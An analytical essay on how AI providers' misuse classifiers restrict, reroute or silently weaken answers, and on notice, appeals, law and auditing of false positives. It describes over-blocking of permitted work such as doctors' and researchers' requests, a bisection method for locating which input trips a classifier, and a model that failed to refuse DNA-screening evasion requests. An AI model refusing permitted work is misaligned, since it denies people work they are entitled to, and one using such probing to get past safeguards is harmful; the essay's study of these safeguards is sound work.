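The flag rate more than triples in both visible cases, but false positives rise in only one. Telling the cases apart requires labels for a sample of flagged requests. Anthropic hasn't made even the simpler comparison possible, because the revised section 1.5 omits the 0.03% estimate without replacing it.

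A proper test would use two groups of attackers. Anthropic would notify one group of every flag and silently weaken the other group's flagged answers. For each group, it would find the threshold that holds attackers to the same low success rate, then count how many permitted machine-learning requests that threshold blocks. Anthropic's claim is right if notifying attackers requires a much lower threshold that blocks many more permitted requests. Anthropic already pays people to attack its classifiers and keeps 30 days of traffic, so it could probably run this test. Outsiders can't run it because they don't have the silent version.

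### What users lose

Users can't report a mistaken restriction if they don't know about it. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that complaints about refusals have helped Anthropic make its classifiers more precise over the years, and that restricting users silently would remove both this information and much of the incentive to improve. Anthropic could still label a sample of traffic itself, but its reviewers would have to decide whether a request about training software came from a rival lab or a doctoral student, often without context the student could have supplied. Outsiders also couldn't have checked Anthropic's claim of "very few false positives".

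Silence also spreads suspicion to people whom the safeguard never touched. Suppose the model normally gives a bad answer 10% of the time and a weakened model does so 60% of the time. Using Bayes' rule, the chance that a bad answer came from the safeguard is

P(weakened | bad answer) = 0.6*p* / (0.6*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*))

where *p* is the share of the user's requests that the safeguard affects. At the overall rate of 0.03%, the result is about 0.2%, so an ordinary user has almost no reason to suspect anything. At 30%, the result is 72%. A researcher who trains small models can't tell which of these figures applies, and may sensibly stop using the model for anything important.

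The scope of a silent safeguard can grow without anyone outside noticing. Users might find that the model had become worse at some kind of work but not know whether the cause was a wider safeguard, a software fault or their own prompts. When safeguards are visible, users can compare the notices with published policy and see when the scope grows. The June card gave pretraining pipelines as an example of restricted work. The current help page for Fable models leaves them out of its examples and adds kernel development, the writing of low-level programs, for certain non-standard chips. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5.5 now has similar classifiers for frontier model development, although Opus 5 does not.

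Silent safeguards can also distort research results. Suppose a researcher measures how well Fable writes training code, and a silent safeguard lowers its success rate from 80% to 50% on 20% of the tasks. The researcher would measure 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74% and report that as the model's ability. The damage is worse if the researcher is using Fable to write the code for an experiment, because a good idea may seem to fail when the fault is in the weakened code.

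When refusals are visible, researchers can report the affected tasks separately, as Vals AI did, or leave them out. Inspect, an evaluation tool from UK AISI, records when a classifier has declined a request and which policy area was involved. It also lets researchers choose a fallback model.

### How notice works

Anthropic's revised system card described three kinds of notice. Users of Anthropic's apps would see which model had answered. Developers using the Messages API would receive a refusal with a structured category. Some other Claude interfaces, where fallback is automatic and users can't configure it, would emit a session event, a record that another program can read.

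The current help page, which covers versions up to Fable 5.2, describes much the same notice in apps. Users see a message that the model has switched and a label on the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. They can also turn off automatic switching. The conversation then pauses when a request is flagged, and they can edit their message or send it to another model themselves. Flagged requests no longer always go to Opus 4.8, since those about biology and frontier development go to Opus 5.

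The API now gives developers more detail. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories:

| Category | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| cyber | Possible cyber harm, such as malware |
| bio | Possible biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods |
| frontier_llm | Possible help with developing competing AI models |
| reasoning_extraction | Asking the model to reproduce its internal reasoning |
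| general_harms | Other areas of the usage policy |

The response also includes a short plain-language explanation, for example that the request could enable cyber harm. Anthropic warns developers that benign work can trigger the classifier for every category except reasoning extraction. If a developer has set up automatic fallback through Anthropic's servers, the response marks where the output switches from one model to another and lists both models and the category.

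Anthropic's API labels both the model's own refusals and blocks by a classifier as "refusal". Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* tells developers to use the category to identify which classifier blocked a request. But some refusals have no category or explanation, which Anthropic says will always be possible, so a developer may not know whether a classifier was involved.

A developer can also miss a notice. The API returns a refusal as a successful response, so software that checks only for errors won't detect it. Anthropic advises developers to count refusals separately. An agent may also start other agents to do parts of its job, and the fallback setting doesn't carry over to model calls made inside the main agent's tools. One of those calls might be refused while the main agent continues.

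The notice reaches the developer first. When a hospital builds an app on the Messages API, a nurse using it will learn of a fallback only if the hospital's programmers pass the notice on.

For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic's servers store which model answered. If a later request in the same conversation also has fallback enabled, the servers usually send it to that model without trying Fable first. The response doesn't include a fallback marker, because no model has declined that request. A developer can still identify the model from other fields in the response, including a record of every attempt. In the apps, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back.

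One false positive can therefore affect many answers. If a classifier wrongly flags the third request in a 40-request conversation and the user never switches back, Opus writes 38 of the answers. Only one of those 38 requests would be counted as flagged, and the user would have seen one notice.

Current information is harder to find for agent sessions. Anthropic's *Session event stream* describes events for messages, errors, tool use and pauses, but doesn't mention one for fallback, and directs readers to a separate reference for the full list. Its first sample program prints messages and errors and ignores most other events, so a developer who copied it could miss a fallback event even if Anthropic's servers sent one.

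### What a notice leaves out

If Fable blocks an API request from the developer whose login service keeps crashing, the developer learns that the category is "cyber" and that the request could enable cyber harm. The response doesn't identify which part of the log caused the block, or even whether the log caused it. Since the classifiers check everything the model reads, the cause might be text that the developer has never seen. The help page suggests editing the previous message, which helps only if that message caused the block.

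The documented fields don't include a score either. With a threshold of 0.5, requests that score 0.51 and 0.99 would produce the same notice. The developer can't tell whether a small change of wording would avoid the block or whether the classifier has misclassified the log as an attack with high confidence. The notice also doesn't distinguish between a block that Anthropic intended, a deliberate safety margin and a mistake. With that information, a user could decide whether to report an error, apply for special access or give up.

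The decision may also depend on the account. Anthropic writes on its Opus help page that it is working to reduce false positives partly by considering "a range of account trust signals". Two people who send the same text could then get different results, and they couldn't learn why from the categories that Anthropic documents.

Whatever reasons the law requires Anthropic to give, it has a security motive for withholding these details. Suppose the log has 64 lines and a single line caused the block. The developer could send half the log, see whether Fable blocks it, and continue with the half that triggers the classifier, finding the line in six rounds. An attacker can use the same procedure to find out which part of a forbidden request needs disguising. A notice that identified the triggering text would save both of them this work. The procedure might not help if the classifier is reacting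 to a pattern across the whole input, which 10a Labs found Fable 5's cyber safeguard can do.

Anthropic charges for refusals in biology and some other categories to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a refused request of 1,000 tokens costs one cent, so 10,000 attempts cost $100. That won't stop a well-funded rival lab, and a biologist who tries to find out why Fable refused a long document has to pay for each try.

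A provider could give honest users more information without giving attackers immediate feedback. For example, it could send each customer a weekly list of affected requests, or show scores only to vetted customers. A weekly list would slow the attacker's search from minutes to months, though an attacker with many accounts could run many searches at once. The list would also come too late for a programmer who needs to fix a login service today, so it would work better alongside an ordinary notice than in place of one.

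### OpenAI's rerouting

Before Anthropic, OpenAI sent some users' requests to a model they hadn't chosen. On September 2, 2025, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would soon route some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the person had selected. OpenAI expected a reasoning model to follow its safety guidelines more consistently and give more helpful answers.

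By the end of the month, subscribers had noticed and were angry. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who complained of "silent overrides" and argued that adults should be able to choose their own model. Willison (2025) preserved the reply from Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who said OpenAI was testing a safety routing system for sensitive and emotional topics. He said that routing happened message by message, that the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked".

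OpenAI had disclosed the policy in advance, but users learned of a particular switch only if they asked, and they had to suspect something before asking. The question "Which model are you?" is also a new message, so the system may send it back to the default model, which could truthfully give its own name. Turley's statement doesn't explain how a user could find out which model wrote an earlier answer.

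The Decoder noted that OpenAI had first presented the routing as a safeguard for acute distress, whereas Turley described it as applying to sensitive and emotional topics generally. The scope may have grown without notice, but the evidence is ambiguous because the September 2 announcement had already referred to "some sensitive conversations" and used acute distress as an example. A label on each rerouted answer would have let users see how widely OpenAI was applying the system.

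Anthropic's hidden safeguard also had a different purpose, which was to make a model worse at a task. OpenAI was sending people to a model it considered better suited to the conversation. People who preferred the original model still lost the choice, but they had less reason to fear that OpenAI had deliberately weakened ChatGPT's answers.

OpenAI also began rerouting some requests in Codex, its coding agent, with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says this was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold but couldn't rule it out, so it turned on the corresponding safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* warned that classifiers would look for suspicious activity and might affect developers and security professionals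 while the company calibrated them.

That is general notice to everyone who might be affected, as section 1.5 was in Anthropic's case. A security engineer can learn from it that some restriction is possible, but not whether a particular answer came from the model the engineer had selected. For the API, OpenAI also warns that it may temporarily limit access to a model while it reviews activity, and that it may occasionally flag legitimate security research.

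OpenAI now also describes notices for individual requests in *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, which covers ChatGPT, Codex and the API. OpenAI says an extra automated check can delay a response. If the response passes, it continues; otherwise, the user may not receive it. OpenAI adds that the notice alone doesn't mean the company has determined that the user broke its rules.

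## How a user can contest a block

In a hypothetical case, an emergency doctor is treating a child who has chewed castor beans, which contain the toxin ricin. She asks Claude Fable 5 how long symptoms can take to appear and when it would be safe to send the child home. The biology classifier flags the question, so the weaker Opus 5 answers it. Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that requests about toxicology still go to Opus 5.

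The doctor might want an answer from Fable to the blocked question, permission to ask such questions in future, or a classifier that stops flagging them for every doctor. Providers handle these three requests through separate channels, and a channel built for one is mostly useless for the others.

### Getting one request reconsidered

Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini all have feedback buttons under their answers. A thumbs-down sends the conversation to the company, where it may help engineers find a mistake, but the request stays blocked. Users can also reword the request and try again, though neither option gets them a decision on whether the block was right.

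Anthropic reviews individual blocks for some customers. *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an Anthropic email that one recipient put online, warns newly approved security professionals that they may still run into mistaken blocks. They should first check that they are using the approved account and that the work isn't something the program never allows, such as developing ransomware. They can then send the details through a "false positive escalation form", and Anthropic's team will review the block. The email gives no deadline and doesn't promise that a successful complaint will release the blocked answer. The form is also offered only to people Anthropic has already vetted for security work, so the doctor cannot use it.

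Formal appeals are mainly for people who have lost their accounts, and all three companies accept them. According to Anthropic's transparency hub, the company banned about 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, received about 52,000 appeals and reversed about 1,700 bans. So users appealed about 3.6% of the bans, and about 3.3% of the appeals succeeded. That success rate could mean nearly all the bans were right, or that the reviews were cursory. The low appeal rate is also hard to interpret, because many of the banned accounts probably belonged to spammers who opened new ones instead of appealing.

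None of the three companies appears to publish how many people contest a blocked or rerouted request, or how many of them win.

### Permission for a kind of work

Users can get standing permission through trusted access programs, of which Anthropic's program for cybersecurity is the best documented. Approval can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved about three hours later. This is only one successful application, and people whose applications fail have less reason to write about them.

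The program had one level of access until October 2026, when Anthropic replaced it with three. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Authorized attacks on power grids, flight systems or interbank transfers |
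| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An in-house team that wants Red Team Access must document its employer's security program, name its leader, confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and show certifications, published research or a redacted test report.

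Approval changes the cyber safeguards on Claude's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but not on Fable, so a member whom Fable keeps blocking has to switch to one of those models. On the Pro plan, Mythos is available only with usage credits, so a subscriber may have to pay extra to get around a classifier's mistake.

The program is also a poor fit for some false positives. Anthropic tells people who review code, patch known issues or triage security alerts that they don't need it, because its generally available models already allow that work. If Fable blocks the developer with the crashing login service and the developer applies to the program, they would be asking for permission to do work that Anthropic already allows.

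A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence, but Anthropic makes that decision too. It can also narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It doesn't appear to have published how many people apply or how many it approves.

None of this would help the doctor, since all three tiers leave the biology safeguards unchanged. Biology is covered by a newer Life Sciences Verification Program. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government, and in September only a set of US organizations could use Mythos 5.1. By November, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic was inviting life sciences researchers to apply. But Anthropic designed the program's safeguards for professional research and development. A doctor who treats poisoned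 patients isn't obviously doing either, though a colleague who studies antidotes might qualify.

Anthropic also told applicants for its rare-disease research grants that projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers "may be eligible for exemptions". Applications closed on August 2.

As written, OpenAI's program would suit her better. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* lists "clinical and public-health work" among the uses OpenAI can approve. Only organizations can apply, so her hospital would have to do it. The hospital would need controls against misuse by its staff and would have to report any suspected unauthorized access within 24 hours. OpenAI could suspend its access at any time without a refund. The form gives no target date for a decision and no way to appeal one. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes access for select institutions that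 have service agreements with the company and acknowledges that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

OpenAI has a program for security work called Trusted Access for Cyber. When it launched in February 2026, individuals could verify their identity online and companies could request access for whole teams. George Liu, a blogger who enrolled in OpenAI's program, writes in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that Anthropic's program is similar.

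Google's arrangements are less clear. Developers who use Gemini through its API can loosen some content filters without applying for permission, but Google keeps other protections on for everyone. It isn't clear which group the misuse probes belong to, and the researchers who described those probes focused on detecting attacks, not on what a wrongly blocked user could do.

### Who the programs leave out

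Anthropic's cyber program excludes everyone on the Free plan. A student with a paid plan could apply for Defense Access, although Anthropic's examples of suitable individuals are independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters. AppSec Santa's impression was that Anthropic looked for public work tied to a specific organization, such as published write-ups or conference talks, which students seldom have. A student who wants to learn penetration testing needs Red Team Access, which no individual can get. In biology, OpenAI accepts "institutionally supervised scientific education", so a student needs a university that is willing to apply.

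Independent researchers can get only the lowest cyber tier. To seek a higher one, a self-employed penetration tester could register a firm and point to a recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. Without that credit or an industry accreditation, the firm must be at least a year old and have two certified testers, which rules out anyone who works alone.

Anthropic's cyber program is open to people outside the United States, since it accepts passports and national identity cards, but they face a vaguer obstacle. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed reasons for refusing an organization that have little to do with its conduct, including the legal environment it works in, the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access, and whether its customers are mainly military, intelligence or police agencies. A security firm in a country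 with broad surveillance laws may fail on these grounds however careful it is, and applying again a week later won't fix the problem. The US government also takes part in reviewing every application for the highest tier.

Confidentiality can also be a barrier. An earlier application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organizations whose contracts stop Anthropic from storing their data. The current program still requires data storage by default but accepts organizations with an exemption for Fable or Mythos.

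Scientists can get cheap access to Claude more easily than full access. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientists around the world. A biologist with one of these seats still has research questions sent to an Opus model.

### Getting the classifier corrected

When Anthropic retrained Fable's biology classifier in August, the change applied to everyone, including people who had never complained, and nobody had to verify their identity. This helped the great majority of people asking about lab results or homework more than any appeal could have.

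The doctor's case is harder because her question involves both clinical work and toxicology, and the update was meant to allow more of the first but not the second. If Anthropic regards the question as clinical, the fallback is a mistake and her thumbs-down is a useful training example. If Anthropic regards it as toxicology, the classifier worked as intended, and she would have to persuade the company to change its policy. She can't tell from her notice which view Anthropic takes, so she can't know whether to report a mistake or argue for a policy change.

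Corrections are also slow, and users can't force them. The August update came two months after launch, and Anthropic didn't explain how much users' reports had influenced it. A user who sends a report can't find out whether it made a difference.

### What the law requires

Under Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a hosting service that restricts a user's content, or suspends all or part of its service to them, because the content broke its terms must give clear and specific reasons. It must state the facts and the rule it relied on, whether it used automated means, and how the user can seek redress. Article 20 gives users of online platforms at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform can't decide those complaints by automated means alone. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified independent body, whose decision isn't binding.

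That would give the doctor most of what she lacks, but the articles probably don't cover her. The Act defines hosting as storing information that a user provides, at the user's request. Anthropic does store her conversation, and sending her to a weaker model could arguably count as suspending part of the service. But the classifier restricts an answer that the company's own model would have written, not information that she provided. Articles 20 and 21 are even less likely to apply, because an online platform has to spread users' information to the public, and her chat is private. They might apply to chats or custom chatbots that users publish. Classifying ChatGPT's search function as a very large search engine wouldn't make these three articles apply to it, because they cover hosts and platforms.

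The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies regardless of the kind of service. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where a contract or the person's consent justifies such a decision, the company must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In a 2025 case about credit scoring, the EU's highest court ruled that people subject to these decisions can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

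A classifier's block is about as automated as a decision can be, but it may not be significant enough. One fallback that still produces a decent answer from Opus 5 almost certainly isn't. A scientist whose paid work stops for weeks or someone who loses an account has a better argument.

In 2024, an Amsterdam court ruled against the social network X, which had automatically reduced the visibility of a user's account without telling him. The court held that the restriction affected him significantly, partly because he used the account for his profession. It also found that X had broken Article 17 of the Digital Services Act and its contract with him as a paying subscriber. This is a lower court's ruling about a social network, so it doesn't bind anyone deciding a case about a chatbot, but it would still be useful to a customer whom a provider had restricted without telling them.

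Under EU consumer law, the Digital Content Directive requires a digital service to match its contract and what consumers can reasonably expect. If it doesn't, consumers can ask the company to fix it, and if that fails, they can get a price reduction or end the contract. A subscriber who paid for Fable and received Opus might make such a claim, but Anthropic announces the fallback in advance and labels the answers. The hidden safeguard of June 2026 would have been much easier to challenge, because it was designed so that customers wouldn't know about it.

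The remedy may also be small. If 1% of requests on a $20 monthly subscription fall back from Fable to Opus, and Opus's answers are worth half as much, the fair reduction is $20 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 10 cents a month. The directive protects only people acting outside their trade or profession, so it would cover the student but probably not the doctor on her shift.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers, but individuals can't sue under the same law. They would have to rely on their contract, which the company wrote, or on state consumer laws.

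### The Santa Clara Principles

Social networks have faced this problem for longer. In 2018, a group of academics and civil-society organizations published the Santa Clara Principles, which set out what a company owes people when it removes their posts or accounts. Google was among the companies that endorsed them, and a longer version followed in 2021. The core demands are that the company publish how much it removes, tell each user what it removed and why, and let the user appeal to someone who wasn't involved in the first decision. The user should be able to give the reviewer more information and should receive the result with reasons.

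If the principles were applied to chatbots, the doctor could explain that she is treating a child, and a person would read her explanation. Anthropic would also have to publish how many users contested blocks and how many blocks it reversed.

The analogy is weak in one respect, because a blocked answer may never have been written. A moderator can read a wrongly removed post, restore it, and take it down again if restoring it proves to be a mistake. Someone reviewing a blocked answer would have to judge the request, or have the model write the answer and then judge that. If the reviewer releases an answer that turns out to be dangerous, nobody can take it back.

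### Could a provider hear every appeal?

Providers can object that users would contest too many blocks to review. Suppose a company handles 100 million requests a day and restricts 0.05% of them, or 50,000. If users contest 1% of those, reviewers have 500 cases a day. At ten minutes each, these take 83 hours, which requires about ten full-time reviewers. If users contest 20%, the company needs more than 200. A company of Anthropic's size, which already receives an average of about 280 appeals a day against bans, can clearly afford ten reviewers. Whether 20% is realistic depends on how annoyed people are, and many won't bother to contest a block when a weaker model has already answered.

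Gaming is a more serious objection. Attackers have more to gain from an appeal than most honest users. Say that one in 1,000 restricted requests comes from an attacker, that half of the attackers appeal, and that 1% of everyone else does. The share of appeals that come from attackers is then

0.001 × 0.5 / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 4.8%

which is 48 times their share of restricted requests. They can also type "I am an emergency doctor" as easily as she can. A reviewer who believes everyone will help some of them, and one who demands proof has reinvented the trusted access program, with its passports and two-day wait.

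Because individual appeals take time, they help least in urgent cases, when people most want them. The doctor needs to decide today whether to send the child home, so a correct ruling later in the week would come too late to help her. She would use Opus 5's answer or, better, call a poison center. A toxicologist whom the classifier blocks every day would still benefit from a ruling that took a month, because it would prevent years of interruptions.

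Sampled human review avoids most of these problems. People check a random sample of restricted requests, including ones nobody complained about. Attackers can't use this to test their wording, since they don't choose which requests the reviewers read and never get the result. The sample has to be divided by subject. If questions about treating poisoned patients make up 0.5% of all blocks, a random sample of 400 will contain about two of them. If reviewers instead read 100 from that subject and find that 60 were mistakes, the true share of mistaken blocks in that subject is probably between 50% and 69%, which is enough reason to retrain the classifier.

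This would eventually help other doctors, but it wouldn't decide this doctor's case. A provider could add individual review for people it restricts repeatedly, and consider all of a person's blocks together. If ten toxicologists each get 50 wrong blocks, reviewers have ten cases to decide instead of 500. Each case also includes 50 requests as evidence of what the person really does, and that history is much harder to fake than a sentence about being a doctor.

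## What evidence providers publish and what an audit would need

Outsiders can't check most public claims about false positives because they can't see the evidence behind them. Suppose Anthropic reviewed a random sample of blocked requests and announced that 5% of the blocks were mistakes. To check that figure, an outsider would need to see the sample, the rules the reviewers applied and the version of the classifier that made the decisions.

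### What the companies publish

AI companies put most of their safety evidence in system cards, the documents they release with new models. The table compares Anthropic's card for Fable 5 with OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The Google column is based on its researchers' paper about the Gemini probes, which describes experiments rather than a released product.

| | Anthropic, Fable 5 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Google, Gemini probes |
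|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted subjects | Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, frontier AI development | Biological, chemical and cyber misuse, among others | Cyberattacks |
| Possible consequences | Fallback or a block | Refusals, blocks and bans | Outside the paper's scope |
| Errors on harmless requests | 0.01% refused on the API, 0.49% on claude.ai | 2.2% of benign biology prompts refused | 0.7% of ordinary prompts and 6.7% of security prompts flagged |
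| What those figures leave out | Probably requests that another model answered | Blocks by separate classifiers | Live traffic |
| Breakdown | Seven languages combined into one rate | Biology reported separately | Four kinds of prompt reported separately |

None of these error figures is the false-positive rate of a safeguard in live use. Anthropic's comes closest to normal use because the company ran the test with Fable's classifiers active. The figure it gave at launch, less than 5% of sessions, is the share flagged, and the company didn't break it down by subject.

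OpenAI's figure covers only refusals by the model itself. GPT-6 Astra avoided refusing 97.8% of benign biology prompts, compared with 98.9% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI calls this "a slight regression", although the share refused doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. The share of dual-use prompts that the model handled safely rose from 91.1% to 97.0%, so readers can weigh the extra refusals against the gain in safety. Anthropic's August biology update did not include such a comparison.

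OpenAI also applies a stricter boundary to accounts it assesses as higher-risk. For cybersecurity, this boundary disallows most of the dual-use work that the standard policy allows. An error rate averaged over all users could hide a high rate among people whose accounts OpenAI has misjudged. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports a general warning from the company that Astra's safeguards may mistakenly flag legitimate activity, but the warning does not include an error rate.

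The written scope of a restriction can be vague. In its revised section on frontier AI development, Anthropic names three kinds of restricted work and says the classifiers "should not impact the vast majority of AI development or research". An auditor can't test "vast majority" without knowing what share of AI development or research Anthropic considers it acceptable to affect.

### What a change log can establish

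On June 11, 2026, two days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic added corrections to the front of its system card. Most were small, such as changing British spellings to American ones. But in one entry, Anthropic noted that the card had described an initial version of the safeguard against frontier AI development, and that it had since changed how the safeguard behaved.

The entry also lists the passages that depended on the earlier version of the safeguard. Anthropic deleted a footnote about the model's alignment properties under that version. It removed the word "further" from another passage because the safeguard no longer differed in nature from Fable's other ones. It kept its account of the model-welfare concerns but marked them as applying to the earlier version.

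A researcher who measured Fable's skill at writing training code on June 9 can learn from the log that the same test on June 12 would have measured a different system. If Anthropic had replaced the text without saying so, outsiders would have needed their own copies of the original to prove that the hidden safeguard had existed.

The log still omits the old wording, which survives because people like Willison saved it. It also omits the removal of the estimate of 0.03% of traffic. It covers changes to the document more closely than changes to the product. On June 25, Anthropic logged a correction of the alignment risk from "low" to "very low" in the executive summary. July's stricter cyber classifier and August's retrained biology classifier affected far more users, but Anthropic announced them in separate posts. Reconstructing what Fable blocked on a given day therefore requires several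 sources.

OpenAI's card has a similar log, in which a September 22 entry corrects the model's scores on a health benchmark that OpenAI had misconfigured. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises OpenAI for plainly reporting that it adjusted the refusal boundaries of the next version's models after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse. An auditor would want over-refusal scores from just before and after that adjustment.

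Without a dated log of classifier versions, users can't tell whether a change in a model's behavior comes from an update or from ordinary inconsistency. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) reports that, in a single week, Claude Opus refused to explain what a *k*-mer is (a short stretch of genetic sequence of length *k*) but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. Anthropic might have changed a threshold between the two requests, or the classifier might have reacted to something else in the conversation.

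### What outside testers look for

Outsiders test these models before release, but mostly for danger. According to Anthropic's card, the UK AI Security Institute assessed Fable 5's hacking ability, the robustness of its cyber safeguards, its alignment, and whether people can monitor its reasoning. Anthropic ran the tests on benign requests itself. It says outside evaluators' findings contribute to its risk determinations and launch decisions, so a safeguard that blocked large numbers of legitimate users, such as nurses, wouldn't count against the release.

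The testing of GPT-6 Astra was similar. OpenAI had the security company Irregular measure how well the model could attack software. The UK institute's sections of the card cover alignment and monitorability. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that examined Fable's cyber safeguards, focuses on national-security risks.

A reasonable argument for this division of labor is that a missed attack can hurt people who never used the product, while a false positive mainly hurts customers, who can complain or leave. But testers who look only for missed attacks push safeguards toward blocking more. For example, after Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable's cyber classifier, Anthropic published how often the retrained classifier stopped their technique, but not how many additional permitted coding requests it blocked.

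The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, describes 18 days of work. SecureBio got access on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. OpenAI gave it several versions of the model. One had the biology classifiers switched off, one had no biological safeguards, and others had the full set of safeguards that customers would get.

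The most important finding was about harmful requests that the model failed to refuse. With the classifiers off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading DNA-order screening, whereas earlier models had refused them all. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused 100%. SecureBio also ran a test that includes benign questions, and its access would be ideal for measuring over-blocking, because if a tester sends the same permitted questions with the classifiers on and off, any extra refusals come from the classifiers.

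### Measuring benign biology questions over time

The test is BioTIER. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe how 15 experts with doctorates wrote 542 prompts, each of which passed three rounds of review. The prompts fall into three sets:

- **Catastrophe avoidance**: 249 prompts on the most dangerous subjects, such as obtaining live high-risk pathogens, which models should refuse.
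- **Dual-use research**: 149 prompts that models should answer only for verified researchers.
- **Related biology**: 144 benign prompts that models should never refuse, including safe questions about risky subjects.

The prompts vary in tone, length and directness so that a model can't do well just by reacting to alarming words. Each prompt also has labels for its theme, the type of organism and the asker's apparent skill, so a tester can break down the results by these categories.

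Most models do well on the benign set. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 models, of which Beam scored lowest, responding properly to 97.2% of the benign prompts. The others scored between 97.7% and 100%. But SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic says has safeguards similar to Fable 5.1's, answered only 37.3% of the benign prompts on October 29 and 56.7% on November 5.

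That jump amounts to about 28 of the 144 prompts, far too many to be chance. Opus 5.5 still refused about 99% of hazardous prompts, so the classifier apparently became more accurate and not just more lenient. SecureBio could also tell from the type of refusal that the API-level blocks had changed, not the model's own behavior. The result is consistent with Anthropic's announcement four days later, with Fable 5.2, that it had continued to reduce false positives. SecureBio's test is the best published example of outsiders checking such a claim.

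In earlier reruns, SecureBio found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of hazardous prompts had risen from 46% to 74%. Nearly all of the refusals were now API-level blocks, whereas before the model itself had declined. This suggests that Google had added or tightened a separate layer of safeguards. Scores on benign prompts held steady, so the stricter layer didn't noticeably increase over-blocking on this set.

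Repeated testing can show that something changed but not what. Anthropic might have retrained the Opus classifier, moved its threshold, or narrowed its policy and retrained. The benign set also reflects SecureBio's judgment of what everyone should be able to ask. Anthropic may intend to block some of these prompts as part of its safety margin, and would not count those refusals as errors. And 144 prompts are too few to show that an error rate is very low, because a model that answered all of them could still wrongly refuse 2% of similar questions.

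### Evidence that would settle the claims

Existing standards offer a starting point for such evidence. Under the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 principles for evaluating misuse safeguards, developers should state what a safeguard must achieve, collect evidence that it does, and plan to reassess it after release. The institute wrote the principles to address attackers, but the same steps work for over-blocking. The Santa Clara Principles for social networks add regular figures on how much a company restricts and how often it reverses its decisions. SecureBio measures its own assessments against AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent evaluation.

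The table combines these ideas with the problems that Fable's users ran into.

| Evidence | Claim that outsiders could check |
|---|---|
| Written scope with examples of allowed, margin and forbidden requests | That a block was intended |
| Type of intervention, including any change to activations | That the provider doesn't silently weaken answers |
| Flag rate per request, session and user, by subject | That few people are affected |
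| False-positive rate on labeled requests, by subject and language | That errors are rare for everyone, and not just on average |
| Missed-attack rate before and after each change | That fewer blocks didn't come from weaker protection |
| Dated log of policy, classifier and threshold changes | That a reported improvement happened, and why |
| Scores on permitted tasks with the intervention on and off | That affected users lose little ability |
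| Number of contested blocks and reversals | That complaints have an effect |

The provider should publish the false-positive and missed-attack rates together, because it can lower either one by letting the other rise.

An audit would also need to label each blocked request by two standards, whether the provider's policy allows it and whether independent experts consider it harmless. Suppose reviewers read 400 blocked biology requests and find that the policy allows 80 of them, while independent biologists consider 240 harmless. Under the first standard, 20% of the blocks are mistakes in applying the policy. Under the second, 60% of the blocks stopped harmless work, whether because of the policy itself or the classifier's errors. Anthropic's shifting definition of a false positive would matter much less if it published both rates.

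### Extra records for internal methods

An auditor can check why a text filter blocked a request by running the same text through the same filter. For a classifier that reads activations, the auditor also needs the exact version of the model it guards. Shire and Kim found that updating the model can change the error rate of an unchanged probe.

A provider would therefore have to record, for every restriction:

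- the version of the model, the layers that the probe reads and the version of the probe
- the rule for combining token scores, the final score and the threshold
- the version of any second classifier and its weight in the decision
- the version of the policy, and the action that followed

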